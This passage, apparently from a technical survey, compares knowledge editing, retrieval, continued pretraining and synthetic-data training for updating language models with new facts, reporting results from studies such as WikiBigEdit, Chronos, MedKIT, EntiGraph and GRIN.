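so the model kept only a quarter of each step's change. It learned more slowly at first but overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 updates and forgot little. With equal shares of the old and new weights, the model learned faster and later lost ground.

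### What the WikiBigEdit index contained

Retrieval's 97.1% came from an easy test, because the index already contained each test question word for word, with the answer beside it. In the Norvane example, the index would have an entry reading "Who runs Norvane? Lee". A real index would instead hold a press release, which the retriever would have to find among thousands of other documents and the reader model would have to interpret.

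The reworded questions are a fairer test, and retrieval did well on them too. The researchers report a summary accuracy of 78.64%, somewhat below the average in the table, which gives larger steps more weight. Accuracy on questions in a character's voice was 66.16%. Accuracy on reworded questions from earlier steps fell with every new step, even though their entries were still stored, because more and more stored questions resembled the one being asked and the right entry dropped out of the top two. Fetching more entries helped, but the model took three times as long to process a prompt with 100 entries as with one. Even with two, it took about twice as long as without retrieval.

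Retrieval gained only eight points on questions that combine two facts. One example asks for the highest point of the country of which Josef Novak is a citizen. The question doesn't name the country, so its embedding has little in common with that of the entry about the country's mountains. The retriever found the first fact less than half the time and the second even less often, and it found both for only 10% of the questions. When it did find both, the models were hardly more accurate than with the first fact alone. These results show the limits of small models with a single search per question more than a limit of retrieval. Loops that let a model search again with what it has just learned address the single-search problem.

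### Newer editors and a reasoning model

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, confirmed the ranking with newer editors and models of up to 14 billion weights. They let the edited models write freely and had another model judge the answers. This avoids the lenient scoring that had made editing look nearly perfect. Their retrieval method, SCR, keeps the new facts as text and selects the relevant ones for the prompt. The table shows the results after a long sequence of edits to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons at length before it answers.

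| Method | New fact | Reworded question | Reasoning with the fact | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% |
| ROME | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0% | 35.0% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| GRACE | 38.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 15.5% |
| SCR (retrieval) | 90.0% | 90.0% | 45.3% | 15.5% |

AlphaEdit was the only weight editor that still worked, and it did better on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, where it reached 69.5% on the new facts. Reasoning seems to undo some edits. The edit makes the right word likely to come next, but the model then writes several paragraphs before answering and may return to the old fact, for example answering "Ito" after being edited to answer "Lee".

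Ren and colleagues also propose an explanation for the collapse. They collected the internal states of a layer over n inputs and split them into independent directions, ordered by how strongly the states vary along each one. If σ measures that variation, the usual size of the signal along a direction is σ/√n. An edit that shifts the state by c along the direction therefore changes it, relative to its usual size, by

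R = √n × |c| / σ

In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, σ is 4,922 for the strongest direction and 0.0000385 for the weakest. Relative to the usual signal, a shift of the same size is about 128 million times larger in the weakest direction than in the strongest. If each edit adds a small shift in the same weak direction, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits.

Ren and colleagues tested whether the model depends on those weak directions, which the formula doesn't show, by comparing R with performance as the edits accumulated. Higher R went with poorer recall of the new facts for MEMIT (a rank correlation of −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but not reliably for AlphaEdit (−0.20). Both R and the damage increase with every edit, so they could rise together without one causing the other. The researchers call their account a falsifiable hypothesis.

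### Dated questions about 2024 and 2025

In WikiBigEdit a fact has one answer. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, asked about facts that keep changing and attached a date to each question. They collected 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025. In that time, for instance, the title of world's richest person passed between Elon Musk, Bernard Arnault, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison. The test has four kinds of question about events:

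- One date (513 questions): who was the world's richest person on August 20, 2025?
- Several dates (218): who held the title at any point during 2024?
- Several subjects (59): which company's share price rise cost Musk the title on September 10, 2025?
- Before 2024 (111): who was the richest person in March 2014?

These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, whose training text ended in December 2023. The retriever fetched the four facts closest to each question. The last row shows ReAct, a method that lets the model search up to three times.

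| Method | One date | Several dates | Several subjects | Before 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 11.31% | 1.38% | 1.69% | 45.95% |
| ROME | 2.92% | 0.92% | 0.00% | 10.81% |
| MEMIT | 7.99% | 1.38% | 0.00% | 25.23% |
| WISE | 11.11% | 1.83% | 1.69% | 46.85% |
| LoRA | 71.15% | 4.13% | 10.17% | 35.14% |
| Retrieval | 80.31% | 39.91% | 16.95% | 10.81% |
| Retrieval, repeated searches | 64.52% | 47.25% | 32.20% | 6.31% |

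ROME and MEMIT left the model worse than it started. This is consistent with the WikiBigEdit results, where those editors handled only about half as many edits as the 513 made here. Editing is also poorly suited to changing facts because an edit replaces the old answer. When Liu and colleagues asked the model edited with WISE who was the richest person on five dates in 2024, it answered "Elon Musk" every time, which was correct for two of the dates.

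LoRA came close to retrieval on questions about a single date. But the fine-tuned model could answer only 9 of the 218 questions about several dates, so it had learned each fact without being able to list them. It also forgot some earlier facts, answering 39 of the 111 questions about the years before 2024 correctly, compared with 51 before training.

### Why retrieval lost the past

Retrieval did far worse than LoRA on those older questions, answering 12 of 111 correctly. GPT-4o fell from 68 correct answers to 11, and Claude 3 Haiku from 62 to 30. The models still had the knowledge because their weights had not changed, but the test kept them from using it.

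The index held only events from 2024 and 2025. The retriever always returned the four closest facts, however poorly they fitted, so a question about the richest person in 2014 returned facts about Musk, Arnault and Bezos in 2024. The prompt then told the model to answer "using ONLY the retrieved factual statements", so a model that obeyed could not give the correct answer, Bill Gates. In the unaided runs, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge. The instructions for repeated searching were stricter and let the model finish only if the retrieved facts explicitly contained the answer. Repeated searching had the lowest score of all.

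So the loss comes from combining an index that has no history with an instruction to rely only on that index. Liu and colleagues didn't test a milder instruction, but Jeripity Venkata's experiments with instruction wording suggest that one would recover much of the loss. A developer can reverse this kind of loss by rewriting one sentence of the prompt, while the 12 answers the model lost after LoRA are much harder to recover.

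The result still matters in practice because companies often give this instruction to stop a model from inventing things. The index must then include the company's history as well as its news, even if the model already knows that history.

### Chronos: ranking by the date in the question

Liu and colleagues built a retrieval system, Chronos, to fix both the lost history and the weak results on questions about several dates. The model first extracts from the question the people or things it mentions and the period it concerns. The retriever searches for each name separately and scores every stored fact by

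score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × e^(−Δ/τ)

where similarity compares the embeddings of the name and the fact, and Δ is the number of days between the fact's date and the period in the question. Δ is zero for a fact inside the period. The researchers set α to 0.75 and τ to 180 days. A fact 180 days outside the period keeps 37% of its time bonus, and one a year outside keeps 13%.

The search engine in HoH also lowers the scores of older documents, but it uses their age, while Chronos uses the distance from the date in the question. In Chronos, a question about 2024 therefore favors facts from 2024 over this week's news. Chronos treats earlier and later dates alike, however, so it can rank the wrong fact higher. Suppose someone asks who ran Norvane 150 days before Lee's appointment, when Ito had already held the job for six years. If both appointments have a similarity of 0.8, Ito's scores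 0.75 × 0.8 + 0 = 0.60 and Lee's scores 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.43 = 0.71. Both would normally be among the four facts retrieved, and the model must then work out from the dates that Ito was still in office.

To help with that, Chronos arranges the facts in what the researchers call an event evolution graph:

1. It puts the retrieved facts in order of date.
2. It asks the model to write down, from memory, dated facts that bear on the question and fall in the period, and inserts them into the timeline.
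3. It shows the model the timeline and lets it either search once more or add missing facts.
4. It links all the events that involve the same person or thing into a chain.

The model then answers from a text version of the timeline and the chains. For the question about Musk losing the title, the search found that Ellison became the richest person on September 10, 2025, and that Oracle's share price had surged the same day. None of the retrieved facts connected the two events. In step 3 the model added that Ellison cofounded Oracle and answered "Oracle".

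Chronos with Llama 3.1 8B reached 92.40% on single dates, 63.76% on several dates, 61.02% on several subjects and 50.45% on the years before 2024. The researchers also removed one part of Chronos at a time, using GPT-4o.

| GPT-4o | One date | Several dates | Several subjects | Before 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 14.81% | 3.21% | 5.08% | 61.26% |
| Retrieval | 86.74% | 50.46% | 25.42% | 9.91% |
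| Chronos | 96.30% | 66.51% | 71.19% | 63.96% |
| Chronos without facts from memory | 97.66% | 67.43% | 72.89% | 6.31% |
| Chronos without dates in the ranking | 92.01% | 57.80% | 59.32% | 62.16% |
| Chronos without the chains | 89.86% | 49.54% | 50.85% | 60.36% |

Chronos recovers accuracy on older questions entirely through step 2, in which the model writes its own knowledge into the evidence. Without that step, accuracy on these questions drops from 63.96% to 6.31%, because the final prompt restricts the model to the evidence it is shown. The full system answers only three more of the 111 older questions than GPT-4o does unaided, so Chronos mostly lets the model use what it already knows. Step 2 slightly lowers the other scores, probably because some of the remembered facts are wrong or irrelevant.

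The chains and the dates help with the newer questions, especially those about several subjects, though there are only 59 of these. Chronos needs at least four calls to the model per question, while plain retrieval needs one. The index is also easy to search, because it holds 513 one-line facts and the researchers generated the questions from them.

### Cancer trials and an index of real abstracts

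The newest comparison, *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026), gave the retriever real documents. It used the results of cancer trials on whether one treatment is superior to, inferior to or no different from another. It tested five models of four or eight billion weights on 283 results published from 2025 on, which arrived in 48 weekly batches. The retriever searched an index of research abstracts and put the top three in the prompt. The index started with all the abstracts from before 2025 and grew each week.

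Without help, the models chose the right answer from three options 35% of the time, about the same as guessing. The table gives the average change in percentage points on the original questions, on reworded ones and on questions that name the two treatments in the opposite order. SEEKR is a form of LoRA training that also trains again on some earlier examples, and MEMOIR is an editor that adds a memory module to the model.

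| Method | Original question | Reworded | Treatments swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 retrieval | +11.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Embedding retrieval | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Right abstract in the prompt | +27.6 | +19.0 | +23.4 |
| MEMIT | +20.8 | +11.6 | −5.2 |
| MEMOIR | +60.1 | +51.2 | +13.9 |
| LoRA with merging | +51.2 | +38.6 | +20.0 |
| SEEKR | +64.3 | +50.9 | +27.5 |

Retrieval clearly performed worse. Supplying the right abstract adds 27.6 points, but BM25 found it for only 40% of the original questions. That would give a gain of about 11 points, almost exactly what was measured. Thousands of cancer trials resemble each other, and the retriever often returned one with the right disease but the wrong drug combination or stage of treatment. It did much better when the researchers started with an empty index and added only the new abstracts.

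Poor retrieval doesn't explain all the errors. BM25 found the right abstract for 49% of the reworded questions, more than for the originals, but accuracy did not rise. Thede and colleagues also saw models fail to translate a trial's outcome into the comparison the question asked for. When the model could rewrite its query and search again, it found more of the right abstracts, but its answers barely improved.

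The comparison also favors training, just as WikiBigEdit favored retrieval. The LoRA methods trained on the same questions that the first column repeats, with each answer already reduced to one of three options. The retriever had to find a document, and the model had to work out the answer from it. IKE instead looks up stored edits, which contain ready-made answers, and puts them in the prompt. It gained 51 points on the original questions but nothing on the reworded ones.

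Another task, the closest to a question a doctor would ask, gives only the patient's condition and the clinical setting and asks for a treatment recommendation. BM25, a simple retriever, found the right abstract for none of these questions because they don't mention the treatments being compared. Supplying the abstract raised the score by 40 points, but no form of editing or training improved it noticeably.

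Current frontier models would probably narrow the gap. Thede and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did better than Llama 3.1 8B when both had the right evidence, although on the multiple-choice questions this difference was smaller than the loss from poor retrieval. Outside researchers couldn't test editing or fine-tuning Claude's weights for comparison, because Anthropic doesn't release them. None of the four studies changed the weights of a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so their results for editing and training apply to small open models. Their results for retrieval probably understate what a stronger model could do with several searches.

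Training's lead in MedKIT also shrank over time. LoRA with merging gained 39 points on the latest batch but only 16 on earlier ones, while SEEKR gained 51 and 30. Merging had prevented most forgetting in WikiBigEdit, where each step contained tens of thousands of facts. A MedKIT batch averages six facts, and the model may fit so few examples too closely. Retrieval's gain fell by only 2 points, but it was small to begin with, at 4 points on the latest batch and 2 on earlier ones.

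The weight changes also reduced the models' performance on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, by 36% with MEMIT, 79% with AlphaEdit and 4% to 5% with the LoRA methods. Retrieval caused no loss. Ren and colleagues had found AlphaEdit almost harmless to mathematical reasoning after 100 edits, but they warn that it is sensitive to its settings and to the model. MEMOIR, the best of the editors, did little damage but was slow. Standard high-speed serving software can't run it because it changes how the model computes its answers, and it took 100 to 500 seconds on a set of questions that took most other methods 2 to 10.

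## Continued pretraining on fresh text compared with reading it at question time

The trained models in WikiBigEdit and MedKIT learned from question-answer pairs. Continued pretraining needs no such pairs, because the model trains directly on new documents, such as a press release or a year of web pages. Its later answers depend on how much of that text its weights have retained.

### Why one reading is rarely enough

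A model gives every possible next word a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A training step of size η, applied directly to the scores, raises the correct word's score by η × (1 − p), where p is its probability, and lowers every other word's score by η times that word's probability.

Suppose the model gives "Ito" a probability of 90%, "Lee" 2% and all other words together 8% after "The chief executive of Norvane is". The table shows what happens when training repeats the sentence that names Lee, with η = 0.5 and all other words treated as a single word.

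| Training steps on the sentence | "Ito" | "Lee" | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 1 | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| 3 | 63% | 20% | 17% |
| 5 | 39% | 46% | 15% |

After one reading, the model still answers "Ito". Updating the answer is harder in real training than in this example, because each step changes shared weights rather than the scores directly. Many later steps on unrelated pages change some of the same weights, and every new page that still lists Ito as chief executive pushes the answer back. Larger steps help only up to a point. Öncel and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, at a range of step sizes. Its scores on news questions rose with step size up to 0.00003, but at ten times that size they were no better than before training.

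In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) measured how many training steps a model needs to learn a single new fact. They pretrained small models on invented biographies of 25,000 people whose jobs and cities change between 2000 and 2024. They then trained on one new statement at a time, such as John Ivy Bi's move from Google to PepsiCo, until the model gave the new employer a higher probability than the old one. A model with 110 million weights needed about 88 steps on the same fact.

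Learning the new answer took only 51 steps if the model had originally been trained on each person's records in date order instead of shuffled. Across all model sizes, date order reduced the number of steps by 27% to 58%. The date-ordered model started somewhat further from the new answer, but its first step pushed it toward that answer almost three times as strongly. However, it answered questions about earlier years poorly.

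Repeating the same sentence isn't a good way to supply those steps. Wu and colleagues' edited models could recite a passage and still get questions about it wrong. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) say a model needs to see hundreds to thousands of different statements of a fact to learn it. The web easily supplies that many for a famous person's job, but not for the appointment of a small company's new chief executive.

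What a model learns from training also depends on the order in which a fact is stated. A model trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is", a problem Berglund and colleagues named the "reversal curse" in 2023. This happens because training on "The chief executive of Norvane is Lee" raises the score of "Lee" after "Norvane" but doesn't raise the score of "Norvane" after "Lee is the chief executive of". A model with the press release in its prompt has both names available, so it doesn't depend on which came first. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) is a controlled study of this difference between learning from a prompt and learning from training.

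### Sixteen months of web pages and six models

Öncel and colleagues trained on new web crawls, the text a developer would have at hand. They used text from March 2024 to June 2025 in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational English web pages. Five of their six models had a cutoff of December 2023. The sixth, Gemma, had a cutoff of August 2024, so its training text started later. The table gives the change in macro-F1 on Daily Oracle's news questions.

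| Model | Original training tokens per weight | Events after the cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after all the training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.059 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.007 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.028 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.017 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.049 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.023 |
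| Mean | | +0.043 | +0.027 | +0.028 |

The first two means are both statistically significant across the six models. Repeat runs for two models shifted scores by up to 0.015, so small differences between rows mean little. Apart from Llama 3.1 8B, the models with less original training per weight gained more. The researchers note that with six models this pattern could be due to chance. If it holds for larger models, those with the most original training per weight would gain the least.

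The last column matters most for the comparison with retrieval. Öncel and colleagues wrote its questions from pages published after the final crawl, so no model could have read the answers. Scores still rose by 0.028, about two thirds of the 0.043 gain on the ordinary post-cutoff questions. The researchers credit better-aligned knowledge and reasoning about the period and rule out memorized articles. Their explanation seems right, but it means that much of the 0.043 gain is probably not recall of new facts. Only about 1% of the Daily Oracle questions came from articles in the smaller training set, so training had little chance to teach most answers directly.

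Another experiment supports this interpretation. Öncel and colleagues updated Llama 3.2 3B in three rounds, each with half a year of text, and tested it after every round.

| Questions about | Before training | After text from early 2024 | After text from late 2024 | After text from early 2025 | One run on all the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.535 | 0.538 |
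| Early 2024 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0.509 |
| Late 2024 | 0.505 | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.554 |
| Early 2025 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.589 | 0.591 |

Text from early 2024 raised the score on questions about early 2025 by 0.059. The next two rounds, which included the text from early 2025, added only 0.023. The results in the table are also encouraging for regular updates, since three rounds ended with about the same score as a single large run and the score on questions about 2020–2023 did not fall.

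The repeated web pages help explain why. Only 30% to 40% of the addresses in these crawls had never appeared in an earlier one. The model may have trained on many of the other pages before, so each round also refreshes old knowledge. Öncel and colleagues argue that updating works this way in practice, because the developers of most open models don't publish their training text, so nobody can remove the overlap. The overlap also limits how widely the result applies, since a company that trains a model only on its own files gets no such refresher.

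### Answers gained and answers lost

Many individual answers changed in ways that average scores don't show. The next table gives, for each model, the percentage of questions that went from wrong to right, followed by the percentage that went from right to wrong.

| Model | Older events, true/false | Newer events, true/false | Older events, multiple choice | Newer events, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
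| OLMo 2 7B | 26.0 / 9.3 | 25.3 / 13.1 | 7.8 / 5.7 | 11.8 / 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7 / 13.1 | 20.6 / 15.6 | 2.9 / 4.0 | 6.2 / 1.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 20.0 / 12.3 | 21.5 / 16.7 | 15.1 / 11.7 | 11.3 / 8.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 / 10.4 | 18.1 / 13.2 | 8.2 / 10.8 | 8.8 / 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 / 8.5 | 16.0 / 14.2 | 4.8 / 3.7 | 5.2 / 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 / 10.2 | 10.7 / 11.8 | 1.7 / 1.6 | 2.3 / 1.1 |

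Even OLMo 2 7B, which learned the most, lost 9.3% of the older true/false questions. Gains and losses also rise together. Over 191 pairs of measurements from different models and settings, the best-fitting line was

share lost = 0.60 × share gained + 0.025

By this line, a run that gains 20% of the questions would lose 14.5%, and a run has to gain more than about 6% to gain more than it loses. In the experiments, 82% of the configurations gained more than they lost.

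Some of these changes are probably due to guessing. Before training, the models got only 54% to 64% of the newer true/false questions right, so many answers were close to a coin toss and any change in the weights would flip some of them. Individual table entries are also imprecise. For OLMo 2 7B on older true/false questions, this table shows a net gain of 16.7 points, while the same researchers' accuracy table shows a rise of 7. But losses appear throughout this table, and an average gain doesn't help a user who relied on an answer the model now gets wrong.

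General skills held up better. Every model's average score on thirteen standard tests of language, reasoning and school knowledge stayed within 0.01 of its starting value. The largest loss on a single test was about 0.06, on a test of everyday common sense, and occurred in the OLMo 2 models, which had gained much of the new knowledge.

### How to run the training

Training on more text hardly improved scores. Öncel and colleagues compared a strictly filtered set of 6 billion tokens with a more loosely filtered one of 40 billion. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 1B scored the same with either set, and OLMo 2 1B rose only from 0.49 to 0.51 with the larger one. Gemma did no better after seven passes over the small set than after one. In the two models tracked during training, scores leveled off within the first third of the run.

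LoRA did nearly as well as training all the weights if its rank was high enough. On Llama 3.2 3B, post-cutoff macro-F1 started at 0.484 and rose to 0.540 with all the weights trained, 0.525 with LoRA at rank 128, and 0.534 with LoRA at rank 256. LoRA saved memory but not time, because each training step still runs the whole model forward and backward.

These were base models, which only continue text. To make an assistant, developers train a base model on example conversations and then usually on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The gains remained after training on conversations. Training on preferences then improved the updated OLMo 2 7B further but made the updated Llama 3.1 8B slightly worse. Öncel and colleagues recommend training on the new text first, so a developer who updates an assistant this way has to repeat the later stages too.

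The study did not test retrieval. In the nearest comparison, by Dai and colleagues, models approached 90% accuracy on Daily Oracle questions when the prompt contained the article reporting the outcome. After continued pretraining, none of the study's six models correctly answered more than 66% of the post-cutoff true/false questions or 53% of the multiple-choice ones. The gap is roughly 24 points or more, about twice the largest gain from the training, which was 12.2 points for OLMo 2 7B on the true/false questions. The two studies used different models, and the gap would be smaller in practice because a real retriever would often miss the article.

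### Rewriting a small collection before training on it

A private collection is harder to train on than the web because it may state each fact only once. In a 2023 comparison of fine-tuning with retrieval, Ovadia and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on paraphrases of Wikipedia articles. According to Yang and colleagues, this training did not improve the models consistently.

Yang and colleagues suspected that paraphrases vary too little. Their method, EntiGraph, has a language model list the people, places and ideas in a document, then write a new text about every pair and many groups of three, using the document as its source. For a document that mentions Norvane, Lee and the company's auditor, the model would write about Norvane and Lee, about Lee and the auditor, and so on. Lee's appointment then appears in many contexts and in both directions, from Norvane to Lee and from Lee to Norvane.

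One study tested continued pretraining on 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, with 4,609 multiple-choice questions. The researchers used GPT-4 to expand the collection about 350-fold, to 455 million tokens, then trained Llama 3 8B on the result along with some ordinary web text.

| Model | What it had to answer from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Its original weights | 39.49% |
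| Llama 3 8B | Weights after EntiGraph training | 56.22% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original weights and retrieved passages | 60.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | EntiGraph training and retrieved passages | 62.60% |
| GPT-4 | Its original weights | 51.30% |
| GPT-4 | The whole source article | 86.09% |

Training on the raw documents made the model worse. Yang and colleagues think that heavy training on such a narrow collection harmed its general command of English. They stopped at 38 million tokens of plain paraphrases because accuracy was rising much more slowly than with EntiGraph. Training with EntiGraph alone raised accuracy by 16.73 percentage points, about 80% of the 20.86-point gain from retrieval. Combining the two gave the highest accuracy.

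Retrieval was close to perfect by design because every question names the article and its author. A passage from the right article was among the top eight for 99.63% of the questions, though that figure doesn't measure whether the passage contained the answer. GPT-4's score with the full article shows that the 8-billion-weight reader was the weak part. The reader limited the accuracy of both routes, which makes the 80% look better than it would with a strong reader.

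Training would add more if retrieval were poor. Suppose the model received the right article for only 57% of the questions, as in StreamingQA's better searches, and answered the rest from its weights. The original model would then score about 51% and the EntiGraph model about 60%, so training would add more than 8 points instead of about 2. This estimate optimistically assumes that a wrong passage does no harm. The larger gain agrees with StreamingQA, where the fine-tuned readers did better mainly when the retriever had failed.

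EntiGraph adds no facts to the collection, so Yang and colleagues built a small mathematical model to explain why it helps. In it, things are points, and each statement in the documents is an arrow from one point to another. Ordinary training teaches only the arrows in the documents. EntiGraph picks two points at random, looks for a path between them, and writes the direct link as well as each step. If a profile links Lee to a former employer and the press release links Norvane to Lee, the new text can link Norvane to that employer. The language model's knowledge then grows until it covers every pair connected by a path.

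In a large random collection where each point has λ outgoing arrows on average, the share of all pairs that are connected is (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)). This share is the upper limit. With λ = 2, ρ is about 0.20 and the limit is about 64%. With λ = 3, the limit is about 88%. A sparse collection has a low limit, and writing more text does not raise it.

After further training to follow instructions, the EntiGraph model could also summarize an article given only its title and author. Its longer summaries contained more of the article's main points and only slightly more false statements. When the model trained on the raw documents wrote longer summaries, it mostly added false statements. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Yang (2026) still describes learning from small specialized collections as "highly data-inefficient".

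### Claims from new scientific papers

*SCIENCEMETER* (2025) tested updating on research papers instead of news. It used groups of related papers from before and after each model's cutoff, and GPT-4o wrote a true and a false claim for each paper. A model's answer counted as correct only if the model was also confident in it. A confident wrong answer counted as a distortion, and any unconfident answer counted as unknown.

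The models received the new papers either through one of three kinds of training, all with LoRA, or as an abstract in the prompt. The prompt always contained the right paper's abstract, so retrieval errors were not possible. The table gives results for OLMo 2 32B in computer science. The middle column covers claims from older papers that the model judged correctly before the update. The other column covers claims the model had to write about new papers it hadn't known.

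| Method | Old claims still judged correctly | New claims written correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 89.4% | 68.3% |
| Continued pretraining, then question-answer training | 89.5% | 67.7% |
| Question-answer training, then continued pretraining | 89.4% | 68.3% |
| Abstract in the prompt | 99.1% | 79.3% |
| Question-answer training and abstract in the prompt | 96.1% | 80.5% |

After continued pretraining alone, the model confidently wrote a wrong claim for 31.7% of the new papers. With the abstract in the prompt instead, it did so for 9.9%. Combining the two made little difference compared with the abstract alone.

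Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the prompt on one measure, keeping about 11% fewer of its old judgments than the trained versions did. The researchers attribute this to irrelevant text in the prompt distracting smaller models. As in the tests of in-context editing, the prompt contained text that a working retriever would not normally have fetched for the question.

Training also caused more forgetting in some fields than in others. With question-answer training, Llama 3.1 8B kept over 90% of its knowledge in political science but 72% in materials science.

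### Reinforcement learning on new documents

In 2026, several researchers tried to make the weights absorb more from each document by changing the training method. *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of making the model copy given text. But a model can't guess a fact it has never seen. If all its attempts fail, they earn the same reward, which gives no basis for reinforcing one attempt over another.

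Their method, GRIN, first trains the model on simple questions about each document. It then adds a correct reference answer to every group of attempts and scores each answer by

advantage = its reward − the average reward of the group

Suppose eight attempts at "Who runs Norvane?" all wrongly say "Ito" in the required format and earn a reward of 0.5 each, while the reference answer, "Lee", earns the maximum of 2. The nine rewards average 0.67, so the reference answer has an advantage of 1.33 and each attempt has one of −0.17. Training therefore strongly favors "Lee". Once all eight attempts say "Lee" and earn 2, every advantage is zero and training stops reinforcing the answer. Without the reference answer, reinforcement learning reached only 1.8% on facts that were new to the model.

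Hou and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B on two collections of documents. One contains facts unknown to the model. In the other, a program changed facts that the model believed, so that *Resident Evil Village*, released by Capcom in 2021, becomes a 2034 game by the invented Aetheris Studios. The retriever fetched three passages in a single search. Self-Tuning, the strongest of the earlier training methods on average, trains the model on questions it writes for itself.

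| Question type | Retrieval | Right document in the prompt | Self-Tuning | GRIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New facts: one fact | 69.5% | 76.5% | 54.5% | 52.5% |
| New facts: two to four facts | 11.3% | 34.8% | 11.4% | 21.2% |
| New facts: reasoning | 39.3% | 36.6% | 7.1% | 31.7% |
| Contradicting facts: one fact | 70.8% | 84.1% | 35.1% | 54.6% |
| Contradicting facts: two to four facts | 7.3% | 43.1% | 8.3% | 34.4% |
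| Contradicting facts: reasoning | 37.7% | 45.4% | 30.5% | 42.4% |

On average, retrieval beat GRIN on new facts, 40.0% to 35.1%, but lost on contradicting facts, 38.6% to 43.7%. GRIN's advantage comes mostly from questions about several facts, because a single search may not find all the documents that contain them. Searching repeatedly might close that gap. A better reader would close most of the other gaps, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with the right document in its prompt, answered 94% of the questions about new facts and over 99% of those about contradicting facts.

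Old answers also persisted more often after training than with retrieval. Hou and colleagues sampled five answers to each simple question about a contradicted fact and checked whether the old answer appeared in any of them. It did for 24.1% of the questions after GRIN and 8.9% with retrieval. These results cover one round of training, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether repeated rounds would erase what the model learned in earlier ones.

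### Hundreds of questions per article

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *PASTA*, reached a higher score by brute force. They took 128 Japanese entertainment news articles from after the cutoff of Llama 3.1 8B, shortened them to about 500 characters where necessary, and had a language model write 200 paraphrases and 50 question-answer pairs for each. One round of training had three stages:

1. Continued pretraining on the paraphrases.
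2. Fine-tuning on the question-answer pairs.
3. Preference training, in which the model learns to favor the correct answer over the one it had just given itself.

Accuracy on newly written questions rose from 2% to a peak of 68% over seven rounds. With 500 question-answer pairs per article, it reached 82%. Leaving out any one stage lowered the results a great deal, and fine-tuning on questions alone reached only 26%.

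The 82% score comes from test questions about the same articles, written by the same question writer as the training questions. With 500 training questions about a 500-character article, training has covered most possible test questions in some form. Each score also rests on only 100 sampled questions. In the runs with 50 pairs, the model's average score on a Japanese conversation test fell about 14% after seven rounds, from 4.42 to 3.81, though Yamamoto and Kawahara call the drop slight. They did not compare training with retrieval. All 128 articles total about 64,000 characters, which many current models can read in one prompt.

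*ALAS* (Atreja, 2025) automates the whole cycle. An agent plans topics, searches the web, writes questions with answers, fine-tunes a model through a commercial service, and trains it again on whatever it gets wrong. The paper reports that average accuracy rose from 15% to 90% on questions about recent developments, such as new Python releases. This is weak evidence, because the paper still has placeholders in one place where results should be. The method also relies on commercial fine-tuning, the kind of service that OpenAI is closing to its self-serve customers.

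### What training gives that passages don't, and the reverse

A model can use knowledge in its weights without searching for it first. After EntiGraph training, a model asked how dentistry in the US had changed drew on an article in the collection that the question didn't name. It could also compare the same author's commentary on dentistry with his commentary on the film *Fight Club*, although EntiGraph had generated no text about both articles. For that comparison, a retriever would have to identify that the question needs two documents and find them both. Training also gives the model general background on a period, which no single passage contains. Such background seems to be most of what Öncel and colleagues' models acquired.

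Continued pretraining is much less reliable for exact figures. One article in Yamamoto and Kawahara's study reported that three songs by the singer Fujii Kaze had taken the top three places on a chart in Thailand. After continued pretraining on paraphrases of the article, the model placed one of the songs at number 16 in the US, 17 in the UK and 6 in France, and gave similar positions for the other two. None of these positions was in the article. After fine-tuning on questions, the model got the three places right but invented a six-week run at number one. Only preference training removed this false claim. A model with the article in its prompt could have copied the correct places.

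An open-book system can also cite its sources, so a user who doubts that Lee runs Norvane can read the press release. Atreja's system stores the web addresses behind every training example, which lets a developer audit the training set, but nothing in the trained weights links a particular answer to a particular page.

The two approaches differ most in how easily a fact can be removed. If the press release was wrong, someone can delete it from the index, and the next answer won't use it. Continued pretraining stores the fact in weights shared with many other facts, so it is harder to remove. LoRA makes removal a little easier because it leaves the original weights unchanged, so a developer can discard the added weights and return to the earlier model. But this also discards everything else learned in that training, and recovering it requires training again without the press release.

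## Dividing knowledge between the weights and the index

A developer with new text can train the model on it, index it, or do both. Outsiders can learn little about the best split from finished models, because they rarely know what text the models were trained on. Singh and colleagues trained models from scratch for *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, varying the amounts of training text and indexed text separately.

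### One formula for training text and indexed text

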